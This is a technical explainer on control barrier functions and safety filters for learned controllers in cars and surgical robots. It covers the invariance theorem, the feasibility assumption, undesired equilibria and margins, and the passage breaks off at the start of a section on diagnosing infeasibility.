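# Control barrier functions for learned robot and vehicle controllers: the safety guarantee, its feasibility assumption and statistically calibrated margins

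## Safe sets and learned controllers

A control barrier function is a function of a machine's state that engineers use to correct a controller's commands so that the machine, such as a car, drone or surgical robot, never leaves a chosen set of states. The controller is the program that reads the sensors and decides, many times a second, what the motors should do. More and more controllers are produced by machine learning, so nobody wrote their rules by hand, and nobody can tell from their parameters what they will do in an unfamiliar situation. A control barrier function sets a condition that every command must meet before it reaches the motors, without changing the controller itself. A theorem guarantees that the machine stays in the set if its commands always meet this condition.

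The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are correct, that the state is known, and that the motors are strong enough to satisfy the condition at every state in the set. Engineers most often leave the last assumption unchecked. When the equations, the barrier function or the perception system are learned from data, a safety margin has to cover their errors, and choosing that margin statistically makes the guarantee probabilistic.

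### State, input and two machines

The state x of a machine is a list of numbers that suffices, together with the future commands, to predict how the machine will move. The input u is what the controller can set freely at each moment, such as a torque or an acceleration. Actuators have limits, so u has to come from a set U of permitted inputs. Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose equation of motion has the form

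x' = f(x) + g(x)u, with u in U.

Here x' is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift (how the state changes when the input is zero) and g(x) describes how strongly each input pushes on each component of the state. "Affine" means that u is only ever multiplied by a function of the state, never squared or inside a sine. Forces and torques enter the laws of mechanics in this way, so the form covers many robots and vehicles. It also makes the rate of change of any smooth function of x linear in u, up to a constant, and a computer can search quickly for inputs that satisfy a linear condition.

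The first of two running examples is a car travelling at speed v, a distance D behind another car travelling at speed w. Its input u is its acceleration, which braking can bring no lower than −6 m/s². The equations are D' = w − v and v' = u, so the drift is (w − v, 0) and g is (0, 1). The controller must hold a speed chosen by the driver, which may well be higher than w. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) used this problem, adaptive cruise control, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* because the desired speed conflicts with the need for distance, while the car and the road surface limit both acceleration and braking.

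The other machine is a surgical robot holding an instrument whose tip is at position p. The surgeon has drawn a sphere with centre c and radius R around the part of a nearby blood vessel that the tip must not touch. In the simplest model, the input is the velocity of the tip, so p' = u, with no drift term and a limit on the speed ‖u‖.

### Acceptable, maintainable and maintained

A state that breaks no rule now can still be unsafe. For the car, the states that break no rule are those with D greater than zero, and for the instrument, those with the tip on or outside the sphere. A car travelling at 30 m/s two metres behind a stationary one is in such a state, but it will hit the other car within a tenth of a second, however hard it brakes. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that flies towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

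For future behavior, it matters whether the current state belongs to a *controlled invariant* set. From every state in such a set, some permitted sequence of inputs keeps the machine in the set forever. This property depends only on the machine and its actuators. A set is *forward invariant* under a particular controller if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it while that controller runs. If the controller respects the input limits, the set is also controlled invariant, because the controller supplies the required inputs. A controlled invariant set may not be forward invariant under a given controller, because a bad controller can drive the machine out of a set that a good one could have kept it in.

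The differences can be large. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues work through the example of an inverted pendulum, a 1 m rod with a 2 kg mass at the top and a motor at its foot that can deliver at most 3 N·m. They accept any lean up to 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and any angular speed up to 0.6 radians per second. With their rounded value of 10 m/s² for gravity, a lean of θ produces a torque of 20 sin θ N·m, so the motor can hold the rod still only up to a lean of about 0.15 radians. If the rod starts at rest with a greater lean, it falls, even if that lean is within the accepted 0.3 radians. They also design a simple feedback controller and prove that it keeps the pendulum within an ellipse of states, which for a rod at rest extends to about 0.07 radians. The controller may cope with somewhat larger leans, but the proof does not cover them.

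A safe set should be provably invariant and also large, because invariance alone is easy to achieve. As Hsu and colleagues point out, a robot that never moves stays forever in the set of collision-free resting positions. Such a robot is of little use.

The words are not used uniformly. Hsu and colleagues reserve "safe set" for a controlled invariant set that contains no failure. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, use it for the set C of states at which a chosen function h is zero or more:

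C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}.

This second convention is the practical one for barrier functions. It defines the safe set as the set of states the controller must keep the system in, so "safe" describes the designer's requirement. A separate proof is needed to show that some permitted input can meet that requirement.

### Nagumo's boundary condition

Suppose that the controller is fixed, so that u = k(x) and the machine obeys x' = F(x), with F(x) = f(x) + g(x)k(x). To find out whether C is forward invariant one might try to compute every possible trajectory. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a look at the boundary is enough. A trajectory is continuous and can leave C only through the boundary, so it suffices that the motion never points outwards there. In symbols, C is forward invariant if and only if

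h'(x) = ∇h(x)·F(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0,

where ∇h is the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h grows fastest.

For the instrument, we can take h(p) = ‖p − c‖² − R², whose gradient is 2(p − c). Nagumo's condition is then (p − c)·u ≥ 0 on the sphere, so a tip touching the sphere may slide along it or withdraw, but may not move inward. For the car, if h is the distance D, then h' = w − v, which does not contain the acceleration. At contact, the condition requires the car to be no faster than the one ahead, but if it is faster, braking cannot correct this instantly. The set of states with D ≥ 0 is therefore not controlled invariant, and a useful h for the car has to depend on its speed.

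This form of the theorem requires two technical conditions and can fail if either is dropped. First, the gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary. Consider a point moving on a line, with the safe set x ≤ 0 and h(x) = −x³. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so h' is zero and the inequality holds even for x' = 1, which takes the point straight out of the set. Second, F must be locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that the velocity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state, so that each starting point has exactly one trajectory. With h(x) = −x and x' = 2√|x|, the boundary condition holds because the velocity is zero at x = 0, but x = t² solves the equation, starts at the boundary and leaves the set.

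In the English version of Nagumo's paper by Menner and Lavretsky (2024), *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, the first theorem establishes only that some solution from each point remains in the set for a while. A later theorem concludes that every solution remains, but it also requires a Lipschitz-type inequality between points outside the set and their nearest points within it. The distinction matters in practice because a controller that switches abruptly between two commands is not Lipschitz. Wabersich and colleagues note that Nagumo's theorem has in general no counterpart for systems that move in discrete time steps, since a step can jump over the boundary without landing on it. This limitation matters for any controller that runs on a computer.

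### Learned controllers and the filter behind them

A learned controller is usually a neural network that takes in the state, or camera images from which the state must be estimated, and outputs a command. In reinforcement learning, a program runs the network repeatedly, mostly in simulation, and scores each run with a reward, such as progress minus a penalty for collisions. It then adjusts the network's parameters to raise the expected score. Imitation learning instead starts from recorded pairs of a state and the command an expert gave in it, and adjusts the parameters until the network's commands differ little from the expert's on average.

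Both procedures optimise an average, whereas invariance concerns every state of a set. Suppose an uneventful drive earns 10 points and a collision loses 100. A controller that collides once in 10,000 drives loses about a hundredth of a point on average, and it could make up for that by driving slightly faster on all the others. A heavier penalty makes collisions rarer, but the score still doesn't reflect states that no run has visited. With imitation, small errors also take the machine to places where the expert never was, and the recordings don't show what to do there. Hsu and colleagues observe that a system may fail *systematically* in some unlikely condition and still count as statistically safe, and they trace regulatory investigations of automated driving systems to this gap.

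A safety filter is a separate layer between the learned controller and the motors, and is an alternative to training safety into the network. At each control step, the learned controller, called the nominal controller in this role, proposes an input. If the proposal meets the safety condition at the current state, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the permitted input closest to the proposal that meets the condition. The filter does not depend on how the proposal was produced, so it works equally well with a neural network, a hand-tuned controller or a person using a joystick.

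*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) supports this division of labour on the grounds that keeping a machine safe is in general simpler than making it perform a task both well and safely. Hsu and colleagues add that the separation need not reduce performance. If the filter blocks only those inputs that would take the machine out of the largest controlled invariant set, the best filtered controller performs as well as the best possible controller designed with safety in mind from the start. However, that largest set is hard to find. The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the method's limit at about six variables. A control barrier function instead uses a smaller set, for which the filter's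 calculation is easy.

The simplest filter applies Nagumo's theorem directly. It does nothing in the interior of the set and switches to a known safe controller at the boundary. Wabersich and colleagues tested it on their pendulum with a deliberately adversarial nominal controller, which applied full torque one way for two seconds, then the other way, then back again. The rod stayed within the set, but the torque chattered violently between the two controllers. A filter built on a control barrier function also kept the rod safe, without the chatter. For comparison, they computed an ideal filter that knew all future commands. It intervened for the first 1.8 seconds and then let every command through, which none of the practical filters managed. Choosing the nearest safe input at each moment thus does not minimize total intervention, and a filter cannot avoid this without knowing the learned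 controller's future commands.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for physical systems, a filter needs fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution, in addition to a correct optimisation.

### From certificates to control barrier functions

Several mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's result, including Bony and Brezis around 1970. The word "barrier" came from optimisation, where a barrier function is a term added to the objective to keep the search away from forbidden regions. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied the term to verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches such as a change of gear. In its basic form, their barrier certificate is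 a function B of the state that is at most zero at all starting states, is positive at all unsafe states, and never increases along the system's motion, so no trajectory can go from a starting state to an unsafe one. This proves safety without computing the set of states that the system can reach, a computation that is often intractable for nonlinear systems.

A certificate verifies a system whose controller already exists. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with staying within constraints, had meanwhile extended invariance to systems with inputs. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer combined certificates with viability theory under the name "control barrier function". They required that at each state some input make h' ≥ 0. This condition is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary away from the boundary, because a machine that obeys it can never let h fall.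 If h measures the car's spare distance, a car that has dropped back a hundred metres is not allowed to close the gap again.

The modern version loosens this. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada presented it in 2014, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, with a function that grows to infinity at the boundary and may rise freely far from it. Their longer paper with Xu in 2016 added the form now in general use, in which h shrinks to zero at the boundary and may fall in the interior, but only at a limited rate, h' ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary this is Nagumo's condition again. Ames and colleagues, in the 2019 survey, credit viability theory with the special case h' ≥ −h. They generally prefer the vanishing h to the exploding function because h still has a value outside the safe set, where noise or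 a modelling error may put the machine.

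## The barrier inequality and what it guarantees

To check the barrier inequality h' ≥ −α(h) at a given state, a computer has to know how h' depends on the input. The chain rule splits it into a part that the input cannot affect and a part that it can:

h' = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

L_f h and L_g h are Lie derivatives, which are rates of change of a function along a given direction of motion. L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change if the input were zero. L_g h(x) is a row of numbers, one for each input, each equal to the amount that one unit of that input adds to h'. At a known state both have fixed values, so the barrier inequality is a linear condition on u.

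### Definition

Let C be the safe set {x : h(x) ≥ 0} and let D be a set of states that contains C. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues call a continuously differentiable h a control barrier function on D if there is a function α such that, at every x in D,

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) for some u in U.

(They write the condition with a supremum over U, which is equivalent when U is closed and bounded.) The function α must be continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. It limits how fast h may fall. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, with a positive gain γ in units of one over time. If γ is 0.5 per second and h is 4, then h may fall by at most 2 per second. When h is 1, the limit is 0.5 per second, and when h is 0, h may not fall at all. Where h is negative, the inequality forces it to rise.

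Authors disagree about how large D should be. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) require the inequality only on C, while the definition above also allows a larger D. The proof depends on this choice.

### Why the inequality keeps the machine inside

Suppose a controller satisfies h' ≥ −γh at every state of an open set D around C, and the machine starts at a state where h is zero or more. Write h(t) for the value of h after time t. The proof compares h(t) with the solution of

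y' = −γy, y(0) = h(0),

which is y(t) = h(0)e^(−γt). This y falls as fast as the inequality permits, so h should never drop below it. To show that it doesn't, multiply h' + γh ≥ 0 by e^(γt), which is positive. The left side becomes e^(γt)h' + γe^(γt)h, and this is exactly the derivative of e^(γt)h(t). A quantity whose derivative is never negative cannot decrease, so e^(γt)h(t) ≥ h(0), and therefore

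h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt).

The right side is never negative, so the machine stays in C. To escape, it would have to pass through states just outside C, but those states lie in D, where the inequality still holds and the bound therefore applies.

Besides invariance, the bound guarantees that a machine starting strictly inside C never reaches the boundary in finite time, because h(0)e^(−γt) stays positive. This depends on the choice of α. With α(h) = √h, which is not locally Lipschitz at zero, the comparison solution reaches zero after 2√h(0) seconds, so a machine could touch the boundary but not cross it. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) accordingly assumes a locally Lipschitz α when it proves that the interior of C is invariant.

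The same bound holds for negative starting values. If a gust of wind or a sensor fault has pushed h to −5 and γ = 0.5 per second, h will be at least −1.84 after two seconds, provided the machine is still in D. Ames and colleagues describe this property as asymptotic stability of C.

### What the theorem assumes

If the inequality is known to hold only on C, the theorem requires a nonzero gradient on the boundary. The proof above then has a gap, because the bound no longer covers the states just outside C. Closing the gap requires Nagumo's theorem, which needs the nonzero gradient. Ames and colleagues used Nagumo's theorem in their 2016 proof without stating the gradient condition, but they included it in their 2019 survey. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) makes the condition part of the definition of a control barrier function.

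The function h must also be verified, because with an unverified candidate barrier there may be states where no permitted input satisfies the inequality. The next section covers this problem.

The theorem covers every locally Lipschitz controller that satisfies the inequality, but it does not guarantee that such a controller exists. *Viscosity CBFs* (2025) constructs a system for which h is a control barrier function on the whole plane and yet no controller can keep the machine in C. The safe set C is the unit disc, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Inside the disc, x₁ stays constant and x₂ changes at a rate equal to the input u, which can only be +1 or −1. Then h' = −2x₂u, which is positive or zero when u has the opposite sign to x₂, so the inequality always has a solution. But a machine at (1, 0) leaves the disc under either input, because staying would require zero velocity. The inputs that satisfy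 the inequality jump from −1 to +1 as x₂ changes sign, so no Lipschitz controller can select from them.

Continuity alone is sometimes enough. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) relies on a lemma to that effect for what it calls minimal control barrier functions, and takes α to be linear. With a linear α and an open D, continuity is enough because the comparison proof applies to any solution, unique or not.

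Finally, the model must be accurate, because the computer calculates h' from f and g. Suppose the true h' can fall short of the calculated one by up to d. Then the controller guarantees only h' ≥ −γh − d, and repeating the proof with h + d/γ in place of h shows that h can sink no lower than −d/γ. For the car, an error of 1 m/s in the measured speed of the car ahead can reduce the distance by up to 2 m when γ is 0.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies how the guarantee weakens gradually with errors in the equations of motion. If 2 m is too much, the designer has to tighten the inequality by a margin.

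Nagumo's theorem requires a condition only on the boundary of C, while the barrier inequality must also hold inside it. In principle, this adds no restriction when C is bounded. Ames and colleagues prove that if C is closed and bounded and some controller keeps the machine in it, then h satisfies the inequality for a suitable α. The proof finds, for each level r, the fastest fall of h among states with h between 0 and r, and chooses α to lie above it. The result can fail for unbounded sets. In their counterexample, h' equals x₁h + 1 along the motion. On the boundary h' is 1, so the set is invariant, but just inside it h can fall arbitrarily fast where x₁ is very negative, so no α satisfies the inequality. In practice, the designer usually fixes α beforehand, so a filter may well forbid harmless inputs.

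### The nearest safe input

Given a proposal k(x) from the nominal controller, the safety filter solves

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over all u in U, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

If U is also described by linear inequalities, such as upper and lower limits on torque, this is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Such problems are quick to solve. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run at 200 to 1,000 updates per second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

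With one barrier and no input limits, nobody needs a solver. Define

η(x) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)k(x) + α(h(x)),

the amount by which the proposal satisfies the inequality, or fails to if η is negative. The answer is

u = k(x) if η(x) ≥ 0,

u = k(x) − η(x) L_g h(x)ᵀ / ‖L_g h(x)‖² if η(x) < 0.

The second line follows from geometry. The permitted inputs form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to L_g h. The shortest path from the proposed input to that boundary runs along L_g h, since any sideways component would lengthen the correction without raising h'. The correction is just long enough to make the inequality an equality.

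The formula divides by ‖L_g h‖², so it is undefined where L_g h is zero, which happens at states where the input has no immediate effect on h. If L_g h is never zero and the functions that enter the program are locally Lipschitz, the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz, as the theorem requires. Adding input limits can make the controller lose this property, and Ames and colleagues say they have no assurance of Lipschitz continuity once their program contains force limits.

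The surgical instrument's tip moves at the commanded velocity, so for h = ‖p − c‖² − R², L_f h is zero and L_g h is 2(p − c)ᵀ. Suppose the protected sphere has a radius of 5 mm, the tip is 6 mm from its centre and γ = 1 per second. Then h = 36 − 25 = 11 mm², and the inequality requires 2·6·s ≤ 11, which limits the inward speed s to 0.92 mm/s. If the surgeon commands 3 mm/s inward and 2 mm/s sideways, the correction reduces the inward speed to 0.92 mm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, because it acts only along the line to the centre.

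### A car behind a slower car

The car needs an h that depends on its speed as well as on the distance. Ames and colleagues use a rule of thumb for following distance, half the speedometer reading. Half the speed in km/h, taken as metres, is 1.8 times the speed in m/s, so the rule becomes D ≥ 1.8v and the barrier is

h = D − 1.8v.

Since D' = w − v and v' = u, the derivative of h is h' = (w − v) − 1.8u. So L_f h is w − v and L_g h is −1.8.

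Now let the car travel at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another that travels at a steady 15 m/s, with γ = 0.5 per second. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4 m, so the car is inside the safe set with 4 m to spare. The inequality reads

(15 − 20) − 1.8u ≥ −0.5·4,

which gives 1.8u ≤ −3, or u ≤ −1.67 m/s². The car has more than its required distance and must brake all the same, because it is closing at 5 m/s. Suppose the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². Then η = −5 − 1.8 + 2 = −4.8, the correction is 4.8·(−1.8)/3.24 = −2.67, and the filter sends 1 − 2.67 = −1.67 m/s² to the motors and brakes.

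If the learned controller keeps commanding more speed, the filter keeps the two sides of the barrier inequality equal, and h follows the comparison solution, 4e^(−0.5t) metres. After two seconds the car has slowed to 17.4 m/s, with a margin of about 1.5 m. Its speed then approaches 15 m/s and its distance approaches 27 m. The car brakes hardest at the start, at 1.67 m/s².

The gain γ determines how early the filter acts. In the same situation, γ = 0.1 requires braking at 2.56 m/s², while γ = 1.25 merely forbids acceleration. With γ = 2 the filter would even allow the car to speed up by 1.67 m/s², and the braking would come later. On the boundary, where h is zero, γ drops out altogether. At these two speeds the car must then brake at 2.78 m/s² whatever the gain, so a large γ only postpones the intervention. (Whether the brakes can deliver what the inequality demands at every state of C is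 the feasibility question again.)

### When the input does not appear at once

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. It is one for D − 1.8v and two for the distance D, since D' = w − v and, when the car ahead holds a constant speed, D'' = −u. Position constraints on machines driven by forces generally have relative degree two, because forces affect position only through velocity. For such an h, L_g h is zero everywhere, so at each state the barrier inequality permits either every input or none, and the filter cannot use it to correct the input.

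The high-order construction builds a second function out of the first. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) treats constraints of this kind, and Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, set out the general recipe. For relative degree two, start with ψ₀ = h and define

ψ₁ = ψ₀' + α₁(ψ₀).

If ψ₁ stays at zero or above, then h' ≥ −α₁(h), which is the ordinary barrier inequality for h, so h stays at zero or above as well. And ψ₁ contains h', so its own derivative contains the input. The filter therefore enforces

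ψ₁' ≥ −α₂(ψ₁).

For higher degrees, one repeats the step until the input appears. The guarantee covers only states where ψ₀, ψ₁ and so on are all nonnegative, which can be a much smaller set than C.

With h = D and linear functions with gains γ₁ and γ₂, the car has ψ₁ = (w − v) + γ₁D, and the condition on the acceleration becomes

u ≤ (γ₁ + γ₂)(w − v) + γ₁γ₂D.

With a gap of 40 m, a closing speed of 5 m/s and both gains at 0.5, this condition permits any acceleration up to 5 m/s². The headway barrier required braking here. Both filters enforce their barriers, but this one prevents only contact. A car that accelerates as much as the filter allows will close in on the car ahead, slowing as it approaches, until their bumpers almost touch.

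The guarantee also depends on the starting state. At a distance of 8 m, closing at 5 m/s, ψ₁ is −5 + 4 = −1. The cars have not touched, but the state lies outside the protected set, so the theorem does not apply. Raising γ₁ to at least 5/8 = 0.625 makes ψ₁ zero or more and brings the state into the set. Ames and colleagues give the general rule for linear functions, in what they call exponential control barrier functions. Each gain must be positive and large enough for the machine's starting state. They apply this method to a simulated walking robot that must place its feet on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The swinging foot must stay inside one circle and outside another so that it lands on the stone. Both constraints are on position and have relative degree two.

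None of this shows that the required input lies within the actuator limits. In 2016, Ames and colleagues gave their own construction for higher relative degree and noted that it may no longer be valid when the input has limits.

### Safe and stuck

A machine at rest inside C satisfies the barrier inequality, because h' is zero and −α(h) is zero or less. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the machine never reaches its goal. In computer science terms, the barrier theorem concerns only safety (nothing bad ever happens), not liveness (something good eventually happens).

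A safety filter can prevent a nominal controller from reaching a goal that it would always reach without the filter. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* for a very simple system, a point in the plane that moves at whatever velocity the controller chooses. The goal is the origin, and the obstacle is a disc of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). The quadratic program has the barrier inequality as a hard constraint and, as a soft constraint, a requirement that the control Lyapunov function V = 3x₁² + 0.5x₂² decrease. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. When the two constraints conflict, the program enforces the barrier inequality and relaxes the requirement that V decrease.

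The conflict is complete at (0, 4.5), the top of the disc, on the far side from the goal. Decreasing V there would mean moving straight down into the obstacle, so the optimal permitted input is zero and the point stops. This equilibrium also attracts nearby points. Because x₁² has six times the weight of x₂², V rises steeply to the left and right, and a point displaced sideways along the disc slides back. Even a trajectory that starts at (4, 4), well clear of the obstacle, fails to reach the origin.

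Their theorem determines whether such a point is stable by comparing curvatures. The gradients of V and h are parallel there, ∇V = c∇h with c positive, and the point is stable if V curves more strongly than ch. In the example, h is half the squared distance from the disc's centre minus a constant, so its curvature is 1 in every direction. Since c = 4.5/1.5 = 3, ch has curvature 3. V has curvature 6 in the sideways direction, so the point is stable. With equal weights on x₁ and x₂, the sideways curvature of V would be 1. The resting place would still exist, but the slightest disturbance would send the machine round the obstacle.

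Even without the softened goal constraint, a safety filter can also leave the system at undesired resting points. Mestres and colleagues show this for a nominal controller that would reach the goal from everywhere on its own. Every undesired resting point lies on the boundary of the safe set, because the inequality holds with equality where the filter is active and h' is zero at a resting point, so α(h) is zero and hence h is too. They also show that these points do not depend on the choice of α or on which function h describes the set, so changing γ does not remove them.

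For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the number of these equilibria is odd and the unstable ones (saddle points, from which almost every disturbance leads away) outnumber the stable ones by exactly one. With a plain filter and the nominal velocity −(6x₁, x₂), the example above has three: the stable point at the top and two saddles, at about (1.37, 3.6) and (−1.37, 3.6). Since at least one such equilibrium always exists, the best a designer can hope for is a single saddle.

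The filter can also keep a system from its goal without trapping it at a point. Mestres and colleagues construct a three-dimensional system that would drift to the goal without control, but the filter makes it circle forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle. They also prove that any linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has a safe set, bounded by a flat surface, in which some starting states lead to trajectories that go to infinity under every controller that keeps them safe. In two dimensions, a linear α with a large enough gain at least rules out the endless circling.

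Several methods can remove unwanted resting points, each with its own restrictions. Reis and colleagues let V rotate about the goal and add a constraint that keeps its gradient from lining up with that of h near the obstacle. This removes the resting points on the boundary when the inputs can push the state in every direction and h is convex, and in their simulations every trajectory then reached the origin. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies the quadratic program instead. This eliminates resting points in the interior, which the softened goal constraint can cause, but only some of those on the boundary. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) extends the analysis to several obstacles and reshapes V where necessary. Reis and Aguiar also warn that an earlier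 remedy, which perturbs the constraints to break deadlocks, might let a machine stuck on the boundary leave the safe set.

The problem is probably harder to diagnose for a learned controller, because all these results start from a nominal controller with a known goal and known stability. Someone with only a neural network would have to look for the resting points by experiment. Getting stuck may also be risky. Reis and Aguiar point out that a stable resting point can lie arbitrarily close to the unsafe states, which pushes designers towards very conservative margins.

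### Between two samples

The theorem assumes that the inequality holds at every instant. A computer reads the state, solves the quadratic program, and holds the resulting input constant until the next reading (a zero-order hold). This ensures the inequality only at the moment of each reading, because the state changes while the input stays fixed, and h' changes with it. Garg and colleagues list this among the practical problems that need separate treatment.

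Suppose the car is exactly on the boundary, at 15 m/s and 27 m behind a car that is pulling away at 20 m/s. The inequality is 5 − 1.8u ≥ 0, so the filter allows an acceleration of up to 2.78 m/s². A filter that acted continuously would reduce this limit as the car gained speed. A computer that updates ten times a second holds that acceleration for 0.1 s, and h ends at −2.78·0.1²/2 = −0.014 m, so the car is 1.4 cm too close even though every calculation was correct. If the computer updated once a second, the car would be 1.4 m too close.

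A margin closes the gap. Let T be the time between readings, and let L be an upper bound on how fast h' + γh can change while the input stays constant. If the filter enforces

h' ≥ −γh + r with r = LT

at each reading, then h' + γh starts the interval at r or more and loses at most LT before the next reading. It never becomes negative, and the original proof goes through. For the car with steady traffic ahead, h' + γh changes at the rate −u + γh'. With accelerations of at most 6 m/s² in either direction, speed differences up to about 5 m/s and γ = 0.5, L is about 14 m/s². At 200 updates per second the margin is 0.07 m/s, and the braking in the example rises from 1.67 to 1.71 m/s². At ten updates per second the margin is 1.4 m/s and the car has to brake at 2.44 m/s².

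Most of that extra braking is unnecessary in this example. While the car brakes, h' + γh is rising, so the input would have remained safe until the next reading with no margin at all. The bound doesn't reflect this because it must hold for every state and every permitted input, so the car always keeps the worst-case margin.

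## What the feasibility assumption says and how it fails

A safety filter can only return an input if one exists that meets the barrier inequality and respects the actuator limits. The feasibility assumption is the hypothesis that such an input exists at every state of the claimed set C:

max over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x in C.

This is easy to check at a single state. The bracket is linear in u, so if each input has its own upper and lower limit, the bracket is largest when each input is set to whichever limit raises h' more. A computer can do this calculation at every control step. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) adds a check for rounding errors, which classifies the program at the current state as feasible, infeasible or unresolved.

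The assumption is hard to verify because C contains infinitely many states, and discovering while driving that no available input satisfies the constraint is little help to a car already heading for an obstacle at 20 m/s. At such a state the quadratic program has no solution. The software may then repeat the last command, brake fully or drop the constraint, but the theorem does not cover any of these responses.

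### An assumption that contains its own conclusion

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, starts from a deliberately empty theorem, which states that if some controller keeps the machine in C from every starting state in C, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof is immediate because the conclusion repeats the assumption. By the same reasoning, a mass that touches a wall and is moving into it at the speed of light is safe if one assumes that a controller can keep it out.

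The barrier theorem has more content, but it requires h to satisfy the inequality at every state under the true input limits. Kim's next premise is that designers usually take h from geometry, for instance the distance to an obstacle minus a radius. Such an h is only a candidate barrier, because the geometry does not account for how strong the motors are. A designer who applies the theorem to it anyway has assumed feasibility, and Kim concludes that the guarantee then reduces to the empty theorem that the system is safe if something keeps it safe.

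The argument is sound, although "tautology" describes this use of the theorem better than the theorem itself. The theorem replaces a question about all future trajectories with an inequality that we can check state by state. We learn something about the machine by verifying that inequality, not by assuming it holds.

Some papers state the feasibility assumption explicitly. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) proves its result assuming that the quadratic program is feasible at every state in the domain and that its solution is continuous, and notes that feasibility is not guaranteed. It lists the margins for model uncertainty, which are largest at the start, as one cause of infeasibility. A margin protects against errors by requiring more of the actuators, so it can make a feasible program infeasible.

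Kim also rejects several substitutes for verification. A system that succeeds in a million trials may fail in the next one, and a large enough reward can outweigh a training penalty for violating the inequality. A hard constraint in an optimisation problem rules out that trade-off, but it protects the machine only while the problem remains solvable. *Recursive feasibility* is the requirement that the problem remain solvable at all future times.

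### A stopped vehicle ahead

The headway barrier h = D − 1.8v worked well behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. Now suppose that the vehicle ahead is stationary, so w = 0, and that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s². The inequality becomes

−v − 1.8u ≥ −γh.

On the boundary the right side is zero, so the car has to brake at v/1.8 or harder. At 20 m/s, 36 m from the vehicle, that is 11.1 m/s², nearly twice what the brakes can deliver. Changing γ doesn't help, because the condition on the boundary no longer contains it. The brakes are too weak on the boundary at every speed above 10.8 m/s (39 km/h), so the set is not controlled invariant.

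The car can still avoid a crash from this state. Under full braking it stops in 20²/12 = 33.3 m, which leaves 2.7 m, although it violates the headway rule by up to 7 m while braking. At 30 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 54 m, but stopping takes 75 m, so a car that starts at exactly the required gap and brakes fully still hits the vehicle at about 16 m/s. Above 21.6 m/s, the "safe" set contains states from which a collision is certain.

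Ames and colleagues knew of this limitation. They verified the headway barrier only for unlimited wheel force, and in their first simulation the controlled car exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then built a different barrier from the braking limits. This is the usual remedy. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the constraints come from the task, without regard to the actuators, so designers look for a controlled invariant subset of the states that satisfy the constraints.

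For the stationary vehicle, the stopping distance defines such a subset:

h = D − v²/(2·6), with h' = −v − (v/6)u.

Under full braking (u = −6), h' is zero at every speed. Since −α(h) is never positive in C, the inequality always has a solution, whatever α is. At 20 m/s the barrier requires a distance of 33.3 m. At 36 m, this filter needs 5.6 m/s² of braking when γ is 0.5 per second, whereas the headway filter would have needed 11.1 m/s².

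A designer can also keep the headway rule and add the stopping distance to it. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier of this kind, with a further 3 m for the gap at standstill. Without those 3 m, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² would need a gap of 36 + 33.3 = 69.3 m at 20 m/s. Full braking then raises h at 10.8 m/s, so the filter has ample braking in reserve.

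### When the set is at fault, and when the function is

An unsolvable program does not by itself show what the designer should change. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) distinguishes two cases, and the test for the first uses only the boundary of C.

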